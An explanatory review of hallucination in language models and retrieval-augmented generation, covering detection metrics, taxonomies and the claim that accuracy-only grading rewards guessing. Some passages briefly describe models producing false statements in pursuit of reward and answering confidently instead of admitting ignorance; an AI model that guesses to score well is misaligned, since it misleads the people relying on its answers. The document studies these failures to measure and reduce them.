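# Hallucination in language models and retrieval-augmented generation: taxonomies, uncertainty-based detection and layer-wise usable information

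## What does it mean to detect a hallucination?

A hallucination is fluent output from a language model that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Older models often produced obvious nonsense. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) observe that errors have become harder to spot as the writing has improved. Hallucination detection is the attempt to identify such errors automatically, usually by giving each answer an uncertainty score that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong.

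Hallucinations are hard to detect because a false answer can be as grammatical and assured as a true one. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test for machines that includes more than 50,000 questions the accompanying text does not answer. One of its passages lists three American conservation measures: the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. Suppose a user asks a model what the 1937 treaty prohibited, and the model answers correctly from the passage, "The 1937 treaty prohibited the hunting of right and gray whales." The user then asks for the treaty's name, which the passage omits, and the model replies, "The 1937 treaty was the Bald Eagle Protection Act." The crowdworker who wrote the question about the name also supplied that wrong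 answer as a plausible decoy. When Rajpurkar and colleagues tested both computer systems and people, roughly half of all wrong answers to the unanswerable questions matched the decoy exactly.

### Tokens, layers and the output layer

A language model works on words or pieces of words, called tokens. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's example gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text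 and runs the model again. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77.

Question answering uses the same loop. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a probable continuation, and "Darwin" is probable after "Charles". No step in the loop checks the resulting sentence against a source.

Inside the model, the computation runs through a stack of layers, often 30 or more. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes an updated vector to the layer above. The vector for a token after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. At the top of the stack, the output layer turns the last token's hidden state into one raw score per vocabulary token and then turns the scores into probabilities. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) gives the step as a formula:

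p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here x is the text so far, f(x) is the hidden state after the final layer, g(y) is the model's vector for the candidate token y, and the sum runs over all candidates y′. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example with a hidden state of two numbers, (1.0, 0.5), and a vocabulary of four actions for a customer-service agent. The raw scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02.

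In ordinary use nobody looks at the hidden states of the lower layers, but anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them. Many detection methods depend on these recordings.

### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of an outcome is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits. An outcome that is certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. In the customer-service example, looking up the order has a surprisal of 0.65 bits and denying the request has 5.7 bits.

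Entropy measures how spread out a whole probability distribution is. It is the average surprisal of the individual outcomes, each weighted by its probability: H = −Σ p log₂ p. For two equally likely outcomes, it is 1 bit. If one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, their surprisals are 0.15 and 3.32 bits, and the entropy is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits.

The literature uses "entropy" more loosely than this. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives an entropy of 0.90 for a model that assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a central bank raising, cutting or holding interest rates. That figure uses natural logarithms and is equivalent to 1.30 bits. *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency* (Kim, Lamb and colleagues, 2024), the Oxford paper that introduced layer-wise usable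 information, uses "entropy" for the average surprisal of the tokens that actually occur in a question. Under either definition, a low value means that the model has concentrated its probability, but Pesaranghader and Li stress that a model can concentrate it on a wrong answer.

### Answering from retrieved documents

A model that answers from memory has only what training left in its parameters. That excludes private records and anything that happened after training ended. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy, and in its basic form, as Jurafsky and Martin set it out, it has three steps:

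1. Fetch: a search component picks out the passages in a collection that seem most relevant to the question.
2. Insert: the software places those passages in the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
3. Answer: the model generates text from the combined prompt.

If a user asks when *The Magic Flute* premiered, a retrieval-augmented system might fetch several pages about the opera and answer "1791", citing the page that gives the date. The fetched pages, or any other text that comes with a question, are called the context.

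Every token of the answer now depends on the retrieved text as well as the question, but the retrieved text only shifts the probabilities. The model may still produce a continuation that its training made likely but the passages do not support, and the search may have returned irrelevant or incorrect pages.

### What a detector takes in and returns

A detector takes a question, any context and the model's answer, and returns a score. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), which concerns models that answer questions about medical images, defines the detector as a function that maps the image, the question and any further evidence the method obtains from the model to a value between 0 and 1. To turn the score into a verdict, someone must choose a threshold and treat every answer that scores above it as a hallucination, as *Verify when Uncertain*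 (2025) describes. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more good answers.

The literature sorts hallucination detectors into three levels by the access to the model they need. Black-box detectors use only text. Some ask the model to state its confidence, while others sample several answers to the same question and measure how inconsistent the answers are. Gray-box detectors also need token probabilities, from which they compute quantities such as the average surprisal of the answer or semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over distinct meanings. White-box detectors need hidden states or other internal signals, and many train a small classifier on them. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) notes that commercial services commonly expose token probabilities but not internal states. White-box methods are therefore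 mostly an option for people who host the model.

### AUROC and calibration

Suppose a detector gives two hallucinations scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Flagging answers that score above 0.6 catches one hallucination and raises no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both hallucinations but also flags the correct answer that scored 0.5.

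The standard summary, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), avoids choosing a threshold. It can be worked out by hand:

- Pair every hallucination with every correct answer, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Count the pairs in which the hallucination has the higher score. The one at 0.9 beats all three correct answers. The one at 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.1 and loses to 0.5.
- Divide: 5 of 6 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83.

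A tie earns half a point, following the formula in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). If the correct answer at 0.5 had scored 0.4, the AUROC would be 5.5 of 6, or 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC pools all thresholds, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise too many false alarms at the threshold a user needs.

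More access to the model does not reliably give a higher AUROC. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using a shared set of generated answers so that prompts and sampling could not explain differences in score. On Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model in their main comparison, the black-box, gray-box and white-box families averaged 0.661, 0.665 and 0.659. Scores varied much more within a family. Among the white-box methods, MIND reached 0.755 and CCS only 0.567. Methods that use hidden states often gave the best results, though some were among the worst.

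AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five scores above by ten would leave it at 0.83. Calibration depends on their size. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that the probabilities from a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 ranked its right answers above its wrong ones fairly well (AUROC 0.811) but were far too high (calibration error 0.331).

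### Three targets under one name

An AUROC also requires each case to be labelled good or bad, and papers on hallucination detection disagree about what the label means. In *Mycelium*, a study of detection benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) therefore argue that a score describes a detector and a benchmark together, and that scores from different benchmarks are comparable only if their targets and labels match.

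Hallucination detection can target false answers, which conflict with the facts of the world. Jurafsky and Martin define hallucination in this sense. A second target is answers that the context does not support. Belikova and Rykov point out that a statement can be true without support in the given text, or faithful to a text that is itself mistaken. The third target is questions that the model should not answer as they stand, for instance because the context omits information they depend on. The model should then abstain. The benchmark *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts "I don't know", an expression of serious uncertainty, or an objection to the question itself as abstention.

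The whale treaty can illustrate all three. Its real name was the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling. In this example, the user wants answers from the passage only. For the last row of the table, the copy of the passage also misprints the year as 1973.

| Question and reply | Is the reply false? | Does it lack support in the passage? | Should the model abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|
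| Name? "Bald Eagle Protection Act" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Name? "International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Name? "The passage does not give it" | No | No | Yes, and it did |
| Year? "1973" | Yes | No | No |

A high score for the second reply is right if the detector's target is support, but wrong if the target is truth. The third reply causes a different problem because labels for truth and support describe the answer, whereas a label for answerability describes the question and stays the same whatever the model does.

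In the layer-wise work, Kim and colleagues present their AUROC as a test of whether to trust a model's response, but they compute it against labels for whether the passage answers the question. An unanswerable question leads to a hallucination only if the model tries to answer it. In one of their examples, the model is asked only whether the question is answerable, and it correctly responds that it is not.

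The prompt can greatly change how often a model tries to answer a question. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) measured whether models declined unanswerable questions, ignoring whether any answers they gave were correct. On questions from Google users, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 5.7 out of 100 with a plain prompt. The score rose to 85.6 when the prompt mentioned that a question might have no answer. Because the questions and their labels were the same in both runs, a detector of unanswerable questions could have had the same AUROC in both, although the model made up far fewer answers in the second.

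Li and colleagues, by contrast, dropped abstentions from the scoring in *OpenHalDet*, so their figures cover only the answers that a model attempted.

Whether a question is answerable can also be unclear. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) objects that *AbstentionBench* classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable. A very hard mathematics problem has an answer, so a model that declines it because it can't solve it loses credit for what may be the sensible response. The labels can also be wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of their supposedly unanswerable questions by hand and found that 7 had an answer in the passage. A detector that correctly gave those 7 a low score would lose marks.

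## How do surveys classify hallucinations?

Early surveys of hallucination covered systems built for one task, such as summarising an article or turning a table of basketball scores into a match report. Each output had a source to check it against. Chatbots often answer with no source in the prompt, so later surveys added new categories. Some also kept the old category names but changed their meanings.

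### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Following earlier work, it distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts.

One of their examples is an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. Another article discusses when a COVID-19 vaccine might be ready, and the summary adds that China has already started clinical trials. The article does not mention China, so the addition is extrinsic.

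An extrinsic hallucination can be true, and Ji and colleagues note that it can help the reader by supplying background. Most researchers are still wary of it because nothing in the source confirms it. Tolerance is very low for summaries and higher for open-ended conversation, where a reply should also be engaging.

The meaning of "source" also depends on the task. For a summary it is the article, and for a dialogue system it is the conversation so far, sometimes with a set of supplied facts. For question-answering systems, Ji and colleagues found that researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, so a false answer can "contradict its source" even when the prompt contains no document. Alansari and Luqman similarly broaden the terms by comparing a model's output with a reference answer. In their example, naming Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice* is an intrinsic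 hallucination because it conflicts with the reference answer. If the model names the right author but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, the addition is extrinsic because the reference answer omits it.

### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argue that the older scheme suits single-task systems but not general assistants, whose errors are mostly factual. They propose two main classes. A factuality error conflicts with the facts of the world or makes a claim that nobody can verify. A faithfulness error departs from the user's instructions or the supplied text, or contradicts another part of the same answer. The survey divides these into five subtypes:

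- Factual contradiction: the model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone (a wrong entity), or claims that he invented the light bulb, which he only improved (a wrong relation).
- Factual fabrication: the model claims that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. This subtype also includes overclaims, such as crediting the tower with starting the global green architecture movement.
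- Instruction inconsistency: the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers the question instead.
- Context inconsistency: the supplied text places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the summary places it in mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency: while solving 2x + 3 = 11, the model correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

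The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* divides hallucinations into the same two classes, again with two factual subtypes and three kinds of faithfulness error.

The two classes overlap. The summary that misdates the Ebola vaccine is both false and unfaithful. Giving the whaling treaty's real name is only a faithfulness error, and repeating its misprinted year is only a factuality error.

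### Confabulation

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define a narrower class of error, called confabulations. A confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details, such as the random seed used to sample tokens, can change it. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not.

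They exclude three kinds of error that can look the same to a reader: stable mistakes learned from bad training data, such as common misconceptions; false statements that a model produces in pursuit of a reward; and systematic failures of reasoning. They consider it unhelpful to group such different mechanisms together. Their detector measures disagreement among repeated answers, so it cannot help when a model is consistently wrong.

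A reader can find errors in a single summary by comparing it with its article, but has to run the model again to learn whether an error is arbitrary, and therefore a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues scored their detector on all wrong answers, without labelling which were arbitrary. These included errors that repeat across runs, which the detector was not meant to catch, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on how well it finds confabulations.

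### What newer work changes

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with its own taxonomy, redefines the terms of the 2022 survey, with which it shares three authors. In *HalluLens*, "extrinsic" output is inconsistent with the model's training data, while "intrinsic" output is inconsistent with the input or unsupported by it. An unsupported addition to a summary, which the 2022 survey classified as extrinsic, is therefore intrinsic under the new definitions.

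Bang and colleagues also separate hallucination from falsehood, and criticise Huang and colleagues for merging the two. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. Bang and colleagues do not count this outdated answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. But if a user supplies a document placing the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination, even though it is true. This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. For their benchmark, Bang and colleagues assume that the data includes Wikipedia, and they test the limits of a model's knowledge with questions about things that do not exist.

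*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) keeps both of the older splits and adds a long list of specific types. Some describe the content of the error, such as confused dates or several facts wrongly blended into one. "Ethical violations" are defined by the harm they do, and other types are specific to tasks such as writing code or describing images. One error can therefore have several labels. For example, a fake court ruling is both fabricated information and, as a legal inaccuracy, an ethical violation. Cossio sorts causes into data, model and prompt, and organises the material on detection by benchmark and metric. He acknowledges that existing taxonomies overlap and that the field lacks a unified framework.

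*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as any response to a question q that falls outside F(q), the set of acceptable responses. It distinguishes factual errors, faithfulness errors and logical inconsistencies, and limits faithfulness to following the user's instructions. If a user asks when Joe Biden took office and whom he defeated, a reply that gives only the correct date counts as a faithfulness hallucination, though few readers would use that word for an incomplete answer.

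Their definition can also misclassify correct answers. Li, Wang and colleagues concede that it compares wording, so a correct paraphrase missing from F(q) would count as a hallucination. They also add "procedural hallucination", a response whose statements are all true but have no support in the training data, so the model is right by luck. Such a response could easily belong to F(q), in which case the general definition would accept it.

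They attribute hallucinations to mathematical limits on what any program can compute and to practical problems such as stale data and poor calibration. They divide evaluation into manual and automatic, and automatic evaluation into metrics and benchmarks. For faithfulness they list BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how closely an output resembles a reference text. Alansari and Luqman cite the same three metrics as a reason hallucinations go unnoticed. For example, the misdated sentence "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021" shares seven of its eight words, in order, with the correct sentence. ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common, gives it 0.875 out of 1.

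Alansari and Luqman themselves adopt the older categories and concentrate on where errors come from. They trace causes through six stages of development: data collection, model architecture, pre-training, fine-tuning, evaluation and inference (the stage at which the finished model answers users). Evaluation is an odd member of the list, since a weak metric does not make a model produce an error but only lets the error through. They sort detection methods into five groups according to the evidence each uses:

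| Group | Evidence it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | External documents | Depends on the quality of those documents |
| Uncertainty | The model's confidence | Misses errors that the model makes confidently |
| Self-consistency | Agreement among several answers | Struggles with subtle factual errors |
| Learning | Labelled examples of errors | Needs high-quality labels |
| Embedding | Differences in meaning between texts, as measured from vectors | Weakens on unfamiliar subjects and in languages with little data |

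Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, group the causes of hallucination and the methods for detecting it by stage (data, training or inference). They describe each of ten causes as a chain. In one chain, low-quality training data is the root, a question without supporting evidence is the trigger, and a false citation is the result.

The three stages (data, training and inference) work better for classifying causes of hallucination than for classifying detection methods. Lamba and colleagues list entropy under training, because it reflects what the model learned, and also under inference, as a form of confidence estimation. They also list comparing an answer with Wikipedia twice, as "grounded fact-checking" under data and "cross-reference testing" under inference. A high entropy score alone doesn't show which stage caused a suspicious answer.

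### Four wrong answers under eight schemes

Four cases show how far the schemes differ:

- Invented citation: a user asks for a court ruling on airline refunds, supplying no documents, and the model cites a case that does not exist.
- Contradicted source: the model's summary dates the approval of the Ebola vaccine to 2021, and the article gives 2019.
- True addition: the user wants answers only from the passage about the 1937 whaling treaty, which omits the treaty's name, and the model gives the real name from memory.
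- Popular myth: with no document supplied, the model answers that Edison invented the light bulb.

Where a survey does not discuss a case, the label in the table is based on that survey's definitions. The date in the summary contradicts both the article and real-world facts, but the table labels only the conflict with the article.

| Scheme | Invented citation | Contradicted source | True addition | Popular myth |
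|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual fabrication | Context inconsistency | Instruction inconsistency | Factual contradiction |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Confabulation, if it changes on repetition | Confabulation, if it changes on repetition | Not an error | Error, but not a confabulation |
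| Bang and colleagues | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Not a hallucination |
| Cossio | Extrinsic; factuality; ethical violation | Intrinsic; faithfulness | Faithfulness | Factuality |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Factual | Faithfulness | Faithfulness | Factual |
| Alansari and Luqman | Factual fabrication | Intrinsic; context inconsistency | Extrinsic | Factual contradiction |
| Lamba and colleagues | Data or inference stage | Inference stage | Outside the definition | Data stage |

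The schemes mostly agree on how to classify a statement that contradicts the source, but they disagree most about a true statement that the source doesn't contain, partly because "extrinsic" has at least three meanings. Ji and colleagues use it for anything the source cannot confirm, which includes the treaty's real name. Huang and colleagues, restating the older scheme, also require that external knowledge bases cannot confirm the statement, which would exclude the name because an encyclopedia gives it. Bang and colleagues test the statement against the training data, where the name very probably appears. Cossio's definition combines the source and training-data tests, yet one of his examples is the Chinese vaccine trial, which Ji and colleagues had called extrinsic on the source test alone. A published rate of "extrinsic hallucination" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which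 definition was used.

There is a different disagreement over the Edison myth. Huang and colleagues use it as an example of factual contradiction and, in their chapter on causes, of an "imitative falsehood", an error that a model repeats from its training data. Bang and colleagues don't call it a hallucination, because it comes from the training data.

### Why the class matters for detection

Each common way of checking an answer exposes some of these errors and misses others. Repeated sampling exposes the invented citation if the model names a different case each time. It can miss the Edison myth, because a model that has learned the myth may well repeat it every time, and its consistent answers then look like knowledge.

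Comparing the answer with its source catches the wrong vaccine date, but it also flags the treaty's name, which is correct. This comparison cannot detect errors in the source itself, so a summary that copies a misprinted date passes. Checking the answer against a reliable encyclopedia would catch the myth and accept the treaty's name.

In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested how much the type of error matters in practice. They ran 46 uncertainty scores on three models and four tasks, including short questions answered from memory and RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked statements that the supplied context contradicts or does not support. On the short questions, all six families of scores did better than guessing, and most individual scores had moderate to strong AUROCs. On RAGTruth, the family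 averages were closer to 0.5. For one of the models, Llama-2-13B, response length was the best predictor of hallucination on RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.75.

Which score worked best also depended on the task. Agnimo and colleagues compared rankings of the scores with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Average agreement between tasks for the same model was only 0.09 to 0.13, while agreement between models on the same task ranged from 0.30 to 0.71. A score that works well on questions answered from memory may therefore work poorly for checking summaries.

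The tasks, however, differed in answer length and labelling as well as in the type of error. Reference answers to the short questions averaged about 6 tokens, and RAGTruth responses about 194. A language model judged the short answers, while people labelled the RAGTruth responses. Within RAGTruth, the uncertainty scores ranked in much the same order whether the error contradicted the context or lacked support in it. For uncertainty scores, the original distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations seems to matter less than whether the model answers from memory or from a text.

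### Results without common test conditions

Surveys bring together results from studies that used different models, datasets and measures. Lamba and colleagues' table of techniques for reducing hallucinations lists a 10-point gain in exact answers on a set of search questions for retrieval, and a success rate of 0.986 for model editing (changing a stored fact directly in the parameters). Self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own answer, reduces inconsistency from 8.69% to 7.38%. These figures do not show which technique works best, because they measure different things on different data. The chapter on detection describes 14 methods but no experiment that compares them on the same answers.

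The selection of studies is another limitation. Lamba and colleagues started with 157 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and kept 30. They dropped 58, nearly twice as many as they kept, because they could not obtain the full text.

Cossio reports that logical inconsistencies make up 19% of identified hallucinations, temporal errors 12% and ethical violations 6%. These shares depend on which questions the researchers asked, which models they tested and how they classified errors that fit two types.

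Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single detection method works well in all circumstances, and they recommend combining methods with different weaknesses. That is plausible, since the checks give such different results on the four wrong answers, but a list of weaknesses drawn from separate studies cannot show which methods to combine. Experiments that test methods under the same conditions, such as *OpenHalDet* and the comparison by Agnimo and colleagues, are better suited to that question. Agnimo and colleagues cover only three older open models with at most 13 billion parameters, because RAGTruth's human labels apply to a fixed set of responses from those models.

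## Why do models answer when they lack the information?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute such answers to the two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large amount of text, which leads it to make some false statements even if the text contains none. Post-training, which turns this "base model" into an assistant, could teach it to admit ignorance, but developers judge their models by tests that reward guessing. The version of their paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment on four commercial models.

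### From classifying statements to generating them

The argument about pretraining compares generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a plausible statement is valid. A model that generates only valid statements must in effect reject all the invalid ones, so generation should be at least as hard as classification.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let err_iiv ("is it valid") be its error rate on the test, and err the share of its own generated output that is wrong. Then

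err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total the training distribution gives them.

The proof looks at each side of the threshold:

- Accepted errors: each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
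- Rejected valid statements: suppose they carry 30% of the training distribution. If δ is 0, the model also places 30% of its probability on statements it rejects. The valid ones can absorb at most |V|/|E| of that, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

A birthday that never appears in the training text illustrates the bound. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects all of them. The correct date makes up half of the test, so rejecting it makes err_iiv 1/2. The model accepts no dates, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 0.9973, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is the same to four decimal places.

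The result assumes a finite set of plausible statements, each either valid or not, and training text without errors. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in real training text to make models err more. The bound is also informative only if δ is small. They argue that pretraining keeps δ small because a model with a large δ could fit the training text better just by rescaling the probabilities of its accepted statements.

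Post-training need not preserve this property. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the bound allows this because δ is then large. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucination is not inevitable for every language model. Their counterexample is a system that answers using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to anything else.

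### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are typical of what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that would let a model infer one from the others. For these they derive a floor from the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many facts turn up only once, many others have probably not turned up at all. With a probability of at least 99%,

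err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays). Kalai and colleagues summarise the result with an example: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That shorthand depends on a large training set. With δ at 0, the formula gives a floor of about 8% for a million training examples and 18% for 100 million.

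The floor is consistent with the fact that models rarely get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in training text. It does not explain why models are known for inventing references to published papers, which also tend to appear repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Poor representation also affects spelling. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one.

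### How grading rewards a guess

Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and one with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

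OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of the short factual questions in SimpleQA and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank it below o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks penalise errors and state the penalty in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. For a model whose probability of being right is q, the expected score from answering is

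q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t. For a model that is 60% confident, the best choice changes as follows:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 text gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version give 3.)

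Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. The new parts are telling the model about the penalty and adding it to mainstream benchmarks, since specialised hallucination tests have little effect on leaderboard rankings.

Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a safeguard that had the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt announced a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, and the other three models also improved. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

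This shows that the choice of scoring rule can determine whether a safeguard looks worthwhile, but not that developers who adopted the rule would produce models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could do well on tests that state one and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

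The four models in that experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, but models in other tests responded much less. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100 points, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, abstention rates stayed nearly flat across this range. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

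Wang and colleagues then asked each model for its confidence and had a program decide whether to answer by applying the correct threshold. Averaged over penalties of 10 points or more, and scaled by the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004. All ten models improved, which suggests that their stated confidence contained information they had not used. Their scores still stayed below zero, the score for never answering, because they were too confident in many wrong answers.

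How often a model abstains can depend more on the prompt's wording than on the confidence threshold it is given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions, using the rule from Kalai and colleagues. With the threshold t at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the rate (−0.8 percentage points). Without it, the higher threshold reduced abstention. Individual models also made inconsistent decisions across thresholds on up to 40% of questions, for example abstaining at a low threshold but answering at a higher one.

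Small models failed to apply a confidence threshold for answering even when they were told how likely an answer was to be correct. Moon showed them a candidate answer, stated its probability of being correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it, they averaged 0.037. Not knowing how likely they are to be right therefore does not fully explain why small models answer when they lack the information.

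In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), by contrast, the probability GPT-4o gave to its answer was a good predictor of whether it would abstain. The prompt stated no threshold, but the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. A model may therefore have its own confidence threshold and still fail to adopt the user's.

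Training can narrow this gap. An earlier attempt used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises answering questions and is rewarded for right answers and penalised for wrong ones. A target in each prompt set the size of the penalty, but the model's behaviour hardly changed with the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1 at a target of 0.5, and 1, 1, −9 and −9 at a target of 0.9. After these steps, both sets become 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect.

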